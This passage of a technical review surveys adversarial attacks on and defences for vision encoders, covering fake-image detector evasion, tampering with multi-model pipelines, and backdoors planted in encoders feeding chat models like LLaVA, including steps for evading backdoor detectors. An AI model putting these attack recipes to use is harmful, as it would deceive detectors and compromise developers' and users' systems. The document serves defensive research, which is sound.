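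The comparison with FARE is also confounded, because ΔCLIP is a larger network (ViT-H instead of ViT-L), takes larger images and was trained on far more data, including improved captions. An ordinary CLIP model trained on another web collection, LAION-400M, recognised 89.6% of the clean car images, so ΔCLIP's high clean score on them is probably due more to the data than to adversarial training. Applying FARE to an ordinary ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B would be a fairer test of whether hardening has to begin during pretraining.

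LLaVA trained with ΔCLIP scored 120.1 on COCO captions without an attack and 100.1 under attack at 4/255. With FARE, the scores were 106.8 and 52.8. Unlike FARE, ΔCLIP cannot directly replace the original CLIP, because its features do not approximate the original's. Wang and colleagues therefore trained LLaVA to use ΔCLIP's features.

Training the complete chat model on attacked images, in addition to hardening the encoder, raised accuracy on general questions under attacks of size 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training with ordinary CLIP produced a model that failed completely, so this step seems to need an encoder that is already robust.

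*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tries to connect such separately trained encoders to CLIP by learning a single matrix that maps a robust encoder's output into CLIP's feature space. After this mapping, two very large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, retained much of CLIP's ability to classify images by text labels. Both were adversarially trained on web images and captions, then on ImageNet.

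### Better guidance and defences without training

Other successors keep the low-compute fine-tuning but change what it preserves. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several of them and introduces its own method, TRAG. PMG-AFT keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's, while FARE keeps the features close. AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), does both and replaces ImageNet's labelled classes with image-text pairs from the web, as in CLIP's own training. TRAG sets a different limit on feature changes for each image, based on how the original text encoder responds near it.

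Hardening the image encoder leaves the text encoder open to attack. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder with a method called LEAF. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, they report that this greatly improved accuracy on attacked text while preserving the performance of the robust image encoders. This matters for applications where outsiders supply the text, such as image search.

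A developer who cannot change the weights at all can act when an image arrives. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a "counterattack", in which the application adds its own perturbation δ to the incoming image x:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no pixel of δ above 4/255

If x is an attacked image, f(x) is the misleading result the attacker wanted, and moving away from it may undo the attack. The paper reports a significant gain in robustness without any training. But the defense needs extra passes through the encoder for every image, and it also alters images that nobody has attacked. Its real strength depends on whether an adaptive attacker can find a perturbation that still works after the counterattack.

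### Larger budgets and lost detail

Hardened encoders are less robust to attacks that exceed the budget used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues write that the targeted attacks on chat models are "no longer possible" with their encoder, but this holds only for the budgets they tested. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255, LLaVA output the attacker's sentence in 65.0% of attempts with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. With ΔCLIP and additional training at 8/255, it did so in 3.3%. The attacks on commercial chat models also used a budget of 16/255, so a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 would probably protect against them much less than it does against attacks at 4/255.

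Such large changes are at least easier to see. In Wang and colleagues' examples, perturbations against the hardened models were more noticeable than those against ordinary CLIP, and at 16/255 some contained visible fragments of the attacker's sentence. These tests are weak evidence of how the hardened models would handle a small sticker that changes a few pixels completely.

The loss of fine detail may matter more to users, because it affects every image. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. On questions about whether an object was present, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 84.5 to 76.3. With the version trained at 2/255, both scores fell about half as much.

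*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP models on natural but difficult variations of images, in classification, segmentation and question answering. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, so resistance to computed perturbations evidently doesn't ensure that a model handles natural variations well.

Large-scale training seems to avoid much of the loss of detail. With images of the same size, LLaVA answered 45.1% of the questions about text correctly with ΔCLIP and 46.1% with OpenAI's CLIP. Training took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips. Few application developers could afford that, but a publisher would have to train the encoder only once.

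### The next shared target

If thousands of applications adopted the same hardened encoder, attackers would study that encoder instead. They could also use it as a surrogate against applications that have not adopted it, because perturbations computed on hardened CLIP encoders transferred more widely in Mei and colleagues' tests.

That is a weak reason to keep the original CLIP, because an attacker who knows that encoder can reduce its classification accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of 2/255. An attacker with full knowledge of ΔCLIP would still fail on most ImageNet pictures at 4/255.

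Publishing several hardened encoders trained on different data might make it harder to attack many applications with one image. But encoders trained to match images with text tend to share weaknesses, so researchers would need to test whether this variety helps. They could compute perturbations on each of FARE, TeCoA and ΔCLIP, and measure how much these damage chat models built on the other two encoders.

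## Fake-image detectors and multi-model pipelines

Researchers can use detectors of AI-generated images to test directly whether variety among encoders makes attacks harder. Many recent detectors consist of a frozen public encoder and a small classifier that labels each picture real or fake. Anyone who wants a generated picture to pass as a photograph can download the same encoder. Other applications combine the features of several encoders, such as SAM, CLIP and DINO, and an attacker with enough access can interfere with the code and connections between the encoders.

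### A stand-in for the detector's classifier

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors built on CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. Their attack is called SIAA (Surrogate Iterative Adversarial Attack). It assumes that the attacker knows which encoder the detector uses and has its weights, but knows nothing about the classifier. The attacker also needs some labelled real and fake images to train a substitute for the classifier:

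1. Encode the phrases "this image is real" and "this image is fake" with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Run the labelled images through the detector's public encoder.
3. Train one small layer for the text features and another for the image features, so that each image lands near the phrase for its own class and far from the other phrase. Both encoders stay frozen.
4. Alter the target image with 14 steps of projected gradient descent, at a budget of 8/255, to maximise

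‖v − t_true‖ − ‖v − t_other‖

where v is the image's position after the new layer, and t_true and t_other are the positions of the correct and the incorrect phrase. Suppose a generated image starts 0.6 from "fake" and 1.9 from "real", a score of −1.3. If the attack moves it to 1.6 from "fake" and 1.2 from "real", the score rises to 0.4 and the image lies closer to the real ones.

The test set had 9,000 generated images from nine generators and 1,000 real photographs. Success rates cover only images that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

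| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder features only | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Features after a trained linear layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| SIAA | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| Full access to the detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |

*Success rate against a detector built on the encoder named at the top of each column*

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) introduced the features-only attack in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* and tested it on ordinary classifiers, where it was often nearly as effective as an attack with full access. It did much worse on fake-image detectors, perhaps because telling real images from fake ones depends on a few subtle features that a perturbation can miss.

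SIAA may work simply because the attacker has trained a real-or-fake classifier on the right encoder. Musso and colleagues instead credit its combination of text and image features, but the text encoder supplies only two fixed vectors, which the trainable layer can move almost anywhere. Attacking an ordinary substitute classifier, trained on the same images without text, would show whether the text matters.

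### When the attacker guesses wrong

In the main test, the attacker used the same training images and the same random image changes (augmentation) as the detector's developer. Musso and colleagues then removed parts of this knowledge, but only for the CLIP detector:

| What the attacker gets wrong or lacks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier has one layer | 98.1% |
| Classifier has three layers | 99.0% |
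| Augmentation unknown | 98.5% |
| Only 100 real and 100 fake training images | 98.5% |
| Few images and augmentation unknown | 96.0% |
| Different training dataset | 85.0% |
| Different dataset and augmentation unknown | 70.0% |

An outsider will rarely know the developer's training data, so 70% to 85% is a more realistic estimate than 100%. Hiding the classifier's design gives almost no protection. The study leaves fully fine-tuned encoders to future work, and it doesn't test what happens when a website compresses the altered image.

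JPEG compression may considerably reduce the damage that adversarial attacks do to CLIP-based detectors. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of altered images for testing detectors, measures this damage by the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. At a budget of 16/255, the attack lowered the AUC of three CLIP-based detectors by 86.5% to 97.6% of its normal value. After JPEG compression, the loss was 45.2% to 67.2%. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) likewise reports that even severe image degradation weakens such attacks but does not fully neutralise them.

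### Uneven transfer between encoders

SIAA is far less reliable when the attacker has the wrong encoder:

| Perturbation computed on | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | about 56% | 8–10% |
| Swin | about 56% | 99% | 8–10% |
| DINOv2 | 31% | 28% | 56% |

*Success rate of SIAA against a detector built on the encoder named at the top of each column*

Perturbations made on CLIP or Swin rarely fooled the DINOv2 detector, but those made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP and Swin detectors about three times as often. This is partly because the DINOv2 detector was harder to fool even with perturbations made on DINOv2 itself. Compared with SIAA's direct attacks on the same target, transfer attacks succeeded 14% to 18% as often against DINOv2 and 28% to 31% as often when made on DINOv2. By this measure, the gap is about twofold.

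The success rate also understates the damage to the DINOv2 detector. Transferred attacks changed its scores enough to lower its AUC from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.65, but they moved few images across the threshold between real and fake. With a different threshold, the detector might fail on many more images.

Musso and colleagues attribute the resistance to DINOv2's stable self-supervised features and to its register tokens, which are extra tokens that carry no image content and reduce artefacts in the attention maps. They suggest that these smooth the loss and leave an attacker fewer sharp gradients to exploit.

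Other experiments contradict this explanation. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked all four sizes of DINOv2, with and without registers, at the same budget of 8/255. Classification accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.9%, and the attack moved the features slightly further in the versions with registers. *Beyond Classification* (2025) also reports that an ordinary gradient attack severely degraded DINOv2's performance.

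Self-supervised training in general isn't a convincing explanation either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) found that most of the self-supervised models they tested were somewhat more robust than a supervised model in classification, but hardly more robust in segmentation or detection. The original DINO lost 55% of its ImageNet accuracy under attack, the same share as the supervised model.

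The 62% success rate with full access to the DINOv2 detector may partly reflect a weak attack, since it used only 14 steps, compared with 30 in *Robustness Tokens*. Running more steps with several step sizes would show whether the detector really resists attack.

The detectors may also rely on different traces of image generation. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, compared CLIP-based detectors with convolutional ones. Perturbations against CLIP changed mainly broad patterns, while those against convolutional networks changed finer ones, and neither transferred well to the other family. If a DINOv2 detector relies on traces that CLIP and Swin detectors mostly don't use, attacks on those two would not transfer to it. Attacks on the DINOv2 detector could still transfer to the other two if they use some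 of the same traces. Applying De Rosa and colleagues' frequency analysis to all three encoders would test this.

### Whether a different encoder is a defence

Building a detector on DINOv2 instead of CLIP helps against an attacker who has prepared an image for CLIP, but much less against one who knows which encoder it uses. The DINOv2 detector also performed worse on unaltered images, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.88 for the CLIP detector.

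An attacker who cannot identify the encoder can compute one perturbation on several detectors together. Eddoubi and colleagues did this with six detectors and tested the images on a seventh, holding out each of the seven in turn. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the AUC of the held-out detector fell by between 54.7% and 97.6%. A perturbation computed on a single CLIP-based detector barely affected two of the convolutional detectors.

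Most of the unseen detectors had a close relative among the six, so this result does not show that an unusual encoder will fail too. For one convolutional detector, a perturbation computed on its closest relative alone did more damage (93.3%) than the combined attack (87.0%). Eddoubi and colleagues also tested classifiers built on DINOv2, which was not in the attacked group. Their AUC fell by 14.7% without registers and 12.6% with them. A very small vision transformer lost 14.2%, so a drop of this size was not specific to DINOv2. Random noise had lowered the AUC of the original seven detectors by 9.8% to 15.9%, so little of the damage to DINOv2 may have come from the attack's design. However, an attacker can add DINOv2 to the group because it is public.

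Using different encoders is most useful when one image must pass several detectors. If a platform flagged any picture that either a CLIP or a DINOv2 detector called fake, and an attacker used a perturbation made for CLIP, the DINOv2 detector would still catch about 90% of the fakes it normally catches. The platform would also flag more genuine photographs by mistake. An attacker would next try computing a perturbation on all three encoders together, which Musso and colleagues did not do.

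When platforms use different detectors, one altered picture can fool fewer of them. But each detector is no stronger, and someone spreading a fake may need only one platform to accept it.

Developers can also privately vary their copy of a shared encoder. *Robustness Tokens* adds ten secret, trained tokens to the input of a frozen DINOv2. Training needs only 1,600 images and aims to make the features of attacked images match the original features of the clean images. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to between 30.5% and 69.9%, while clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on average. However, the attacker computed the perturbations without the tokens. An adaptive attacker could train similar tokens on the same public encoder and compute perturbations with them in place.

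Detectors with unpublished designs can also fail. In a small test with 50 altered images, the commercial detector Sightengine's recognition rate for generated pictures fell from 66% to 0%, and Hive's fell from 60% to 44%. Detectors that don't use a classifier can be vulnerable too. Some measure how accurately an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, can reproduce the picture. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, fooled three such detectors and found that the altered images transferred between them.

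### Attacking the connection between models

Trident is an open-vocabulary segmentation program that needs no further training. It takes features from CLIP and DINO and uses SAM to decide which patches to average together. With Fᵢ for SAM's features at patch i and W for the attention weights of its last layer, Trident computes

A = normalise( W, keeping only pairs where cos(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) ≥ threshold )

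and multiplies the combined feature map by A. Each patch thus becomes an average of patches that SAM considers similar. Trident then labels the patches using CLIP's text features.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrACK*, attack this process while the program is running. CrACK changes no pixels and no weights, and every encoder still produces its normal output. It has two stages:

1. Use CLIP's features to find out which patches have different content, and replace A with weights that favour those pairs.
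2. Replace each predicted class with one whose CLIP text features are far from its own, using a fixed list of swaps.

Suppose an image has two dog patches with the feature 1 and one grass patch with the feature 0. Trident normally gives the first dog patch weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the patch's weighted average stays at 1. If the weights change to 0, 0 and 1, the average drops to 0 and the patch looks like grass.

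The first stage also mixes SAM's features. Liu and colleagues say this makes similar patches less alike, but their formula gives two similar patches nearly the same mixture, so the patches should remain similar. Most of the attack's effect probably comes from the replaced attention weights.

CrACK lowered Trident's average segmentation score over eight datasets from 45.8 to 1.55. It also reduced the accuracy of LLaVA, a chat model that received Trident's altered features as a visual guide, from 87.4% to 58.3% on questions about whether an object was present. Without any guide, LLaVA reached 86.9%.

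### The access that CrACK needs

To carry out CrACK, the attacker must be able to change the code that joins the encoders, for example by tampering with a software package the developer installs. If the encoders run as separate network services, the attacker could instead intercept and rewrite the features sent between them. The second stage also requires control over the predicted labels, which an attacker who can rewrite only SAM's features would not have.

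Someone with this much control hardly needs a clever method, as Liu and colleagues' own comparison on one dataset shows:

| Change inside Trident | Segmentation score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.1 |
| CrACK's first stage | 15.0 |
| CrACK's second stage | 4.1 |
| Both stages | 2.8 |
| All weights in A set to zero | 3.49 |
| Random weights in A | 24.32 |
| Classes swapped at random | 4.14 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the crude changes would be easier to notice. That is plausible for a matrix of zeros, but randomly swapping classes still produces a valid segmentation map. The attack did just as much damage to SCLIP, which the paper describes as changing only CLIP's own attention. That damage cannot come from a mismatch between two encoders, so it is better evidence of what an intruder can do inside a program than of a weakness specific to combining models.

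An attacker who can only alter an image has much less power, but needs no access to the victim's computers or network. Liu and colleagues tested such attacks and lowered Trident's average score by only 1.51 points. They conclude that attacking the connection is more effective than perturbing any single model, but the two attackers start with very different access.

The image attacks were also weak. They ran for ten steps and targeted one encoder at a time, while Hu and colleagues' far more damaging attack on CLIP ran for 250 steps. A fairer comparison would use one perturbation computed on CLIP, DINO and SAM together, with gradients passing through Trident's averaging step.

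### Testing the whole pipeline

Testing each encoder alone would miss CrACK, because each encoder's outputs and weight files are correct. Blurring, compressing or cropping the image does not stop CrACK either. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it still changed at least 98.9% of the correctly labelled object pixels after each step.

Running a few labelled images through the deployed system would reveal the attack at once, because the score falls almost to zero. Developers can also verify the code that joins the models as carefully as the model weights, and encrypt and authenticate the features sent between services. Liu and colleagues propose checking in real time whether SAM's features and attention weights agree. This check might detect the attack's first stage, but not the second, which changes the labels after the averaging step.

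## Encoders released with a hidden trigger

An attacker can also compromise many applications by planting a backdoor in an encoder before developers download it. A trigger in the image then activates the backdoor. Since 2021, researchers have extended these attacks from classifiers to chat models and to encoders that the victim fully fine-tunes. Detectors have worked well against the early attacks but poorly against the later ones.

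### Two aims in one loss

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, presented what they call the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. The attacker may be a dishonest publisher, or a third party who modifies someone else's encoder and republishes it. The attacker needs a clean encoder f, some unlabelled images, and at least one picture r of the target class, such as a stop sign. The trigger e is a white square in the bottom right corner. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the encoder, f′, to maximise

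s( f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r) ) + s( f′(r), f(r) ) + s( f′(x), f(x) )

averaged over images x. Here x ⊕ e is the image with the square added, and s is cosine similarity. The first term makes every triggered image resemble r. The second keeps r's own features in place, so that a classifier will still recognise it as a stop sign. The third preserves the features of clean images, which hides the tampering and keeps the encoder useful.

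Jia and colleagues tampered with an encoder they had trained themselves, with one that Google had trained on ImageNet, and with OpenAI's CLIP. They then froze each encoder and built classifiers on it.

| Encoder | Traffic signs | STL10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own encoder, trained on CIFAR10 | 81.84 → 82.27 / 98.64 | 76.14 → 76.18 / 99.73 | 58.50 → 69.32 / 99.14 |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 76.53 → 78.42 / 98.93 | 95.66 → 95.68 / 99.99 | 72.55 → 73.77 / 99.93 |
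| CLIP, trained classifier | 82.36 → 82.14 / 99.33 | 97.09 → 96.69 / 99.81 | 70.60 → 70.27 / 99.99 |
| CLIP, text labels | 29.83 → 29.84 / 99.82 | 94.60 → 92.80 / 99.96 | 11.73 → 11.16 / 100.00 |

*Clean accuracy with the original encoder → with the tampered encoder / share of triggered images classified as the target, all in %*

The attack almost always succeeded, and clean accuracy hardly fell. The result for CLIP with text labels on house numbers means little, though, because its accuracy was close to guessing, and even the untampered encoder assigned the target class to 53.55% of the images with the square.

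The attack works only if the victim's classifier recognises r, the picture the attacker chooses. In a test with three different pictures of trucks, the success rate was 99.73% for the first but only 11.64% and 0.23% for the other two, because the classifier misclassified them. An attacker who cannot see the classifier can use several pictures at once, which gave a success rate of 99.24%. One encoder can also carry several backdoors, and with three triggers for three tasks, success rates ranged from 93.35% to 100%.

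### A false picture for a chat model

An attack on a classifier only has to make it choose the wrong label, but a chat model uses far more of the encoder's output. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, wanted the model to describe a chosen target image in detail and keep to that description in conversation. When they tried BadEncoder's method on the CLIP encoder in LLaVA 1.5, it succeeded at most 4% of the time and ruined LLaVA's answers about clean images.

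Their own attack, BadVision, replaces the white square with a faint pattern over the whole image, limited to 8/255:

1. Freeze the public encoder and compute one pattern that moves the features of 5,000 photographs as close as possible to those of the target image.
2. Fine-tune the encoder to close the remaining gap, while keeping the features of clean images the same.
3. During this training, compute decoy patterns that make the features of different images collapse together, and teach the encoder to respond to them as the original encoder would.

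The first step means that the weights need to change less. The third is a countermeasure against detectors that search for a trigger.

When the attack's target was a picture of a cat on a rug, LLaVA described the cat for 100% of triggered images. MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, EVA, did so for 98% to 99%. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger lowered LLaVA's scores by an average of 77.6% of their normal value, while its scores on clean images fell by only 1.4 points. The backdoor also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training, because both versions use the same frozen encoder.

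### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

BadEncoder and BadVision were tested on frozen encoders. Full fine-tuning often erases a backdoor by overwriting the weights that produce it. In one older attack, success fell from 99% to 0% when the victim retrained every layer, according to Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*. Their own attack uses the victim's fine-tuning to activate the backdoor. The attacker must guess the kind of task and the target class, and collect some similar data. The attack then has three stages:

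1. Fine-tune several copies of the encoder on this data, as a victim might. Compute a trigger that produces the target class in these copies but not in the original model.
2. Train the encoder on the task and the backdoor together.
3. Train it again so that, on triggered images, some other class always scores higher than the target.

The attacker releases the result, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. In a test on overhead images with "parking lot" as the target, the trigger succeeded 87.05% of the time with a ResNet50, compared with 2.26% to 22.40% for three older targeted attacks. Jin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the second stage, since models that had learned the ordinary task better also kept more of the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning probably preserves the features the task needs, which the backdoor also uses.

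The trigger's 0.01% success rate before fine-tuning is weak evidence that it was concealed. The released model classified 2.09% of the overhead images correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would give, so it could hardly have produced any particular class reliably.

The attack also worked when the victim used a different collection of overhead images. Its success rate, which counts only images that the trigger moved from another class to the target, was 87.46% with ResNet50, 48.91% with CLIP and 39.74% with DINOv2. The attack failed when the datasets differed more. A backdoor prepared on photographed house numbers worked 45.22% of the time on that dataset but 0.04% of the time after the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although both datasets have the same ten classes.

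### Searching for an unknown trigger

Older detectors scan a finished classifier for a class that inputs are suspiciously easy to push into. They can miss a tampered encoder if the classifier doesn't include the backdoor's target class. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a backdoor aimed at the digit one. The scanner Neural Cleanse flagged the house-number classifier, but not the traffic-sign or STL10 classifiers built on the same encoder. In earlier tests by Jia and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed their house-number classifier as well.

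Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, needs neither a classifier nor labels. It relies on a side effect of the attack: a trigger gives unrelated images nearly the same features. In one tampered encoder, the trigger raised the average similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for a pattern t and a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

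minimise the size of m, subject to an average similarity above 0.99 between images (1 − m) · x + m · t

DECREE flags an encoder if a pattern covering less than about a tenth of the image is enough to act as a trigger. BadEncoder's square trigger on CLIP covered 5%. (The DECREE paper prints the mask inverted, which would reward covering the whole image.)

DECREE's search takes 15 to 20 seconds. It caught 330 of 333 tampered encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. These rates apply to strong backdoors, because Feng and colleagues excluded weaker ones, such as image-targeted attacks with a success rate below 99%. In their tests, an adaptive attack that makes triggered images less alike evaded DECREE, but its success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which would still be enough for many attackers.

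DECREE is weaker against triggers spread over the whole image. It flags an encoder when the smallest trigger pattern it finds measures below 0.1 on its scale, but the smallest patterns it found for BadVision's encoders measured 0.220 (CLIP) and 0.498 (EVA). It also flagged none of the ten Poison-then-Hide models that Jin and colleagues tested, five before fine-tuning and five after.

Jin and colleagues also tested newer detectors. DeDe, which looks for triggered images, rejected 79% to 89% of clean images. CLIP-Inspector did much better, though it works only on CLIP. It reconstructs triggers using images from outside the task, and it flagged all five tampered CLIP models. A repair based on the reconstructed trigger cut the attack's success rate to 2.15%, with clean accuracy at 95.07%.

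### Asking other encoders for a second opinion

Another approach is to check each image as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) does this using only the image and the suspect encoder, with no extra data or training. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder with trusted ones such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar, so a mismatch on an image is a warning sign. A small network is trained on clean images to give a high score to features that all come from the same image and a low score to features from different images. A related network can correct the suspect features. Chen and colleagues report substantial gains against several of the more than ten attacks they tested.

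The mathematical guarantee assumes that a triggered image's features resemble those of another image chosen at random. An attacker can instead choose a target close to the real content, such as a truck for pictures of cars, which should cause less disagreement. An attacker could also look for a trigger that misleads the trusted encoders in the same direction. Perturbations rarely transferred between DINOv2 and other encoders in the earlier experiments, so using several different reference encoders should make such a trigger harder to find.

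### Repair after a reported error

If a backdoor gets past these checks, its first visible sign may be a strange mistake. Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, show how a provider can repair an encoder from one such report. The developer sends a misclassified image and a correctly classified image of the same class. The provider then:

1. covers parts of the misclassified image in turn, to find the pixels most responsible for the difference between the two images' features;
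2. treats those pixels as the trigger and adds them to a set of clean images;
3. fine-tunes the encoder so that the trigger no longer changes an image's features, the reported image resembles its partner, and clean images keep their features.

Mudjacking, which repairs the encoder, cut the attack's success from 99.82% to 2.39% on a small encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor, without lowering clean accuracy. On CLIP, the attack's success fell from 99.92% to 0.42%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.70% to 95.65%. Repairing only the classifier did not work as well, because the encoder still produced the wrong features. Even when given the exact trigger, the best such method classified 58.91% of triggered images correctly, compared with 73.38% for Mudjacking.

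If an attacker uses several triggers, the provider must wait for a report on each. Triggers that span the whole image are a bigger problem, since covering parts of the picture does not reveal them. Against a faint whole-image trigger, Mudjacking lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.14% to 59.82%. When given the exact trigger, it lowered the rate to 7.35%, so finding the trigger is the difficult step. BadVision would probably cause the same difficulty. Mudjacking also needs an honest provider, and developers may have to retrain their classifiers on the repaired encoder.

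Further training can partly restore a backdoor that a repair had weakened. Jin and colleagues pruned rarely active neurons from a fine-tuned model that contained their backdoor, which reduced the attack's success rate to 20.13% and clean accuracy to 61.69%. Further training on clean data restored clean accuracy to 92.38% but raised the attack's success rate to 47.63%. Developers should therefore test for a backdoor again after any later fine-tuning.

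### Tampered weights compared with altered inputs

| | Altered inputs | Tampered weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The image | The image, and the encoder's weights or training data |
| Usual harm | Any error | A chosen class or description |
| Effect of full fine-tuning | Stops some attacks, hardly weakens others | Erases many backdoors, but can activate Poison-then-Hide |
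| Checking where the encoder came from | Does not help | Helps if the publisher is honest and the training data are clean |

Both attackers have to get a modified image to the victim. The backdoor attacker must also get developers to adopt the tampered encoder, but gains a trigger that works on almost any image. Liu and Zhang compared the two attacks using the same target and limit on pixel changes (8/255). On untampered encoders, a universal pattern made LLaVA describe the target for 10% to 53% of images, depending on the dataset, and MiniGPT-4 for at most 3%. With tampered weights, the rates were 98% to 100%. They adapted only one existing attack for the comparison, so a stronger universal pattern might narrow the gap.

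A small patch is also more practical than most computed perturbations because an attacker could print it as a sticker, or choose an ordinary logo as the trigger, without having to control the digital file.

Verifying that a file comes from its original publisher does not help if the publisher collected poisoned training data. Liu, Reiter and Gong describe how an attacker could put triggered images on public websites, with captions naming the target class, and wait for a publisher's web crawler to collect them. When they reproduced this attack with a model trained on 500,000 image-text pairs, the trigger worked 98.22% of the time. Such poisoning seems to give less control over a chat model. Liu and Zhang found that it hardly moved the features of two CLIP encoders towards a chosen image, raising the average similarity by at most 0.033.

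Researchers planted the backdoors in all of this evidence, including Jia and colleagues' "real-world case studies", which used real public encoders. The experiments therefore do not document a real incident with a vision encoder or show how common such tampering is. Incidents could also go unnoticed, since a successful backdoor leaves performance on ordinary images almost unchanged.
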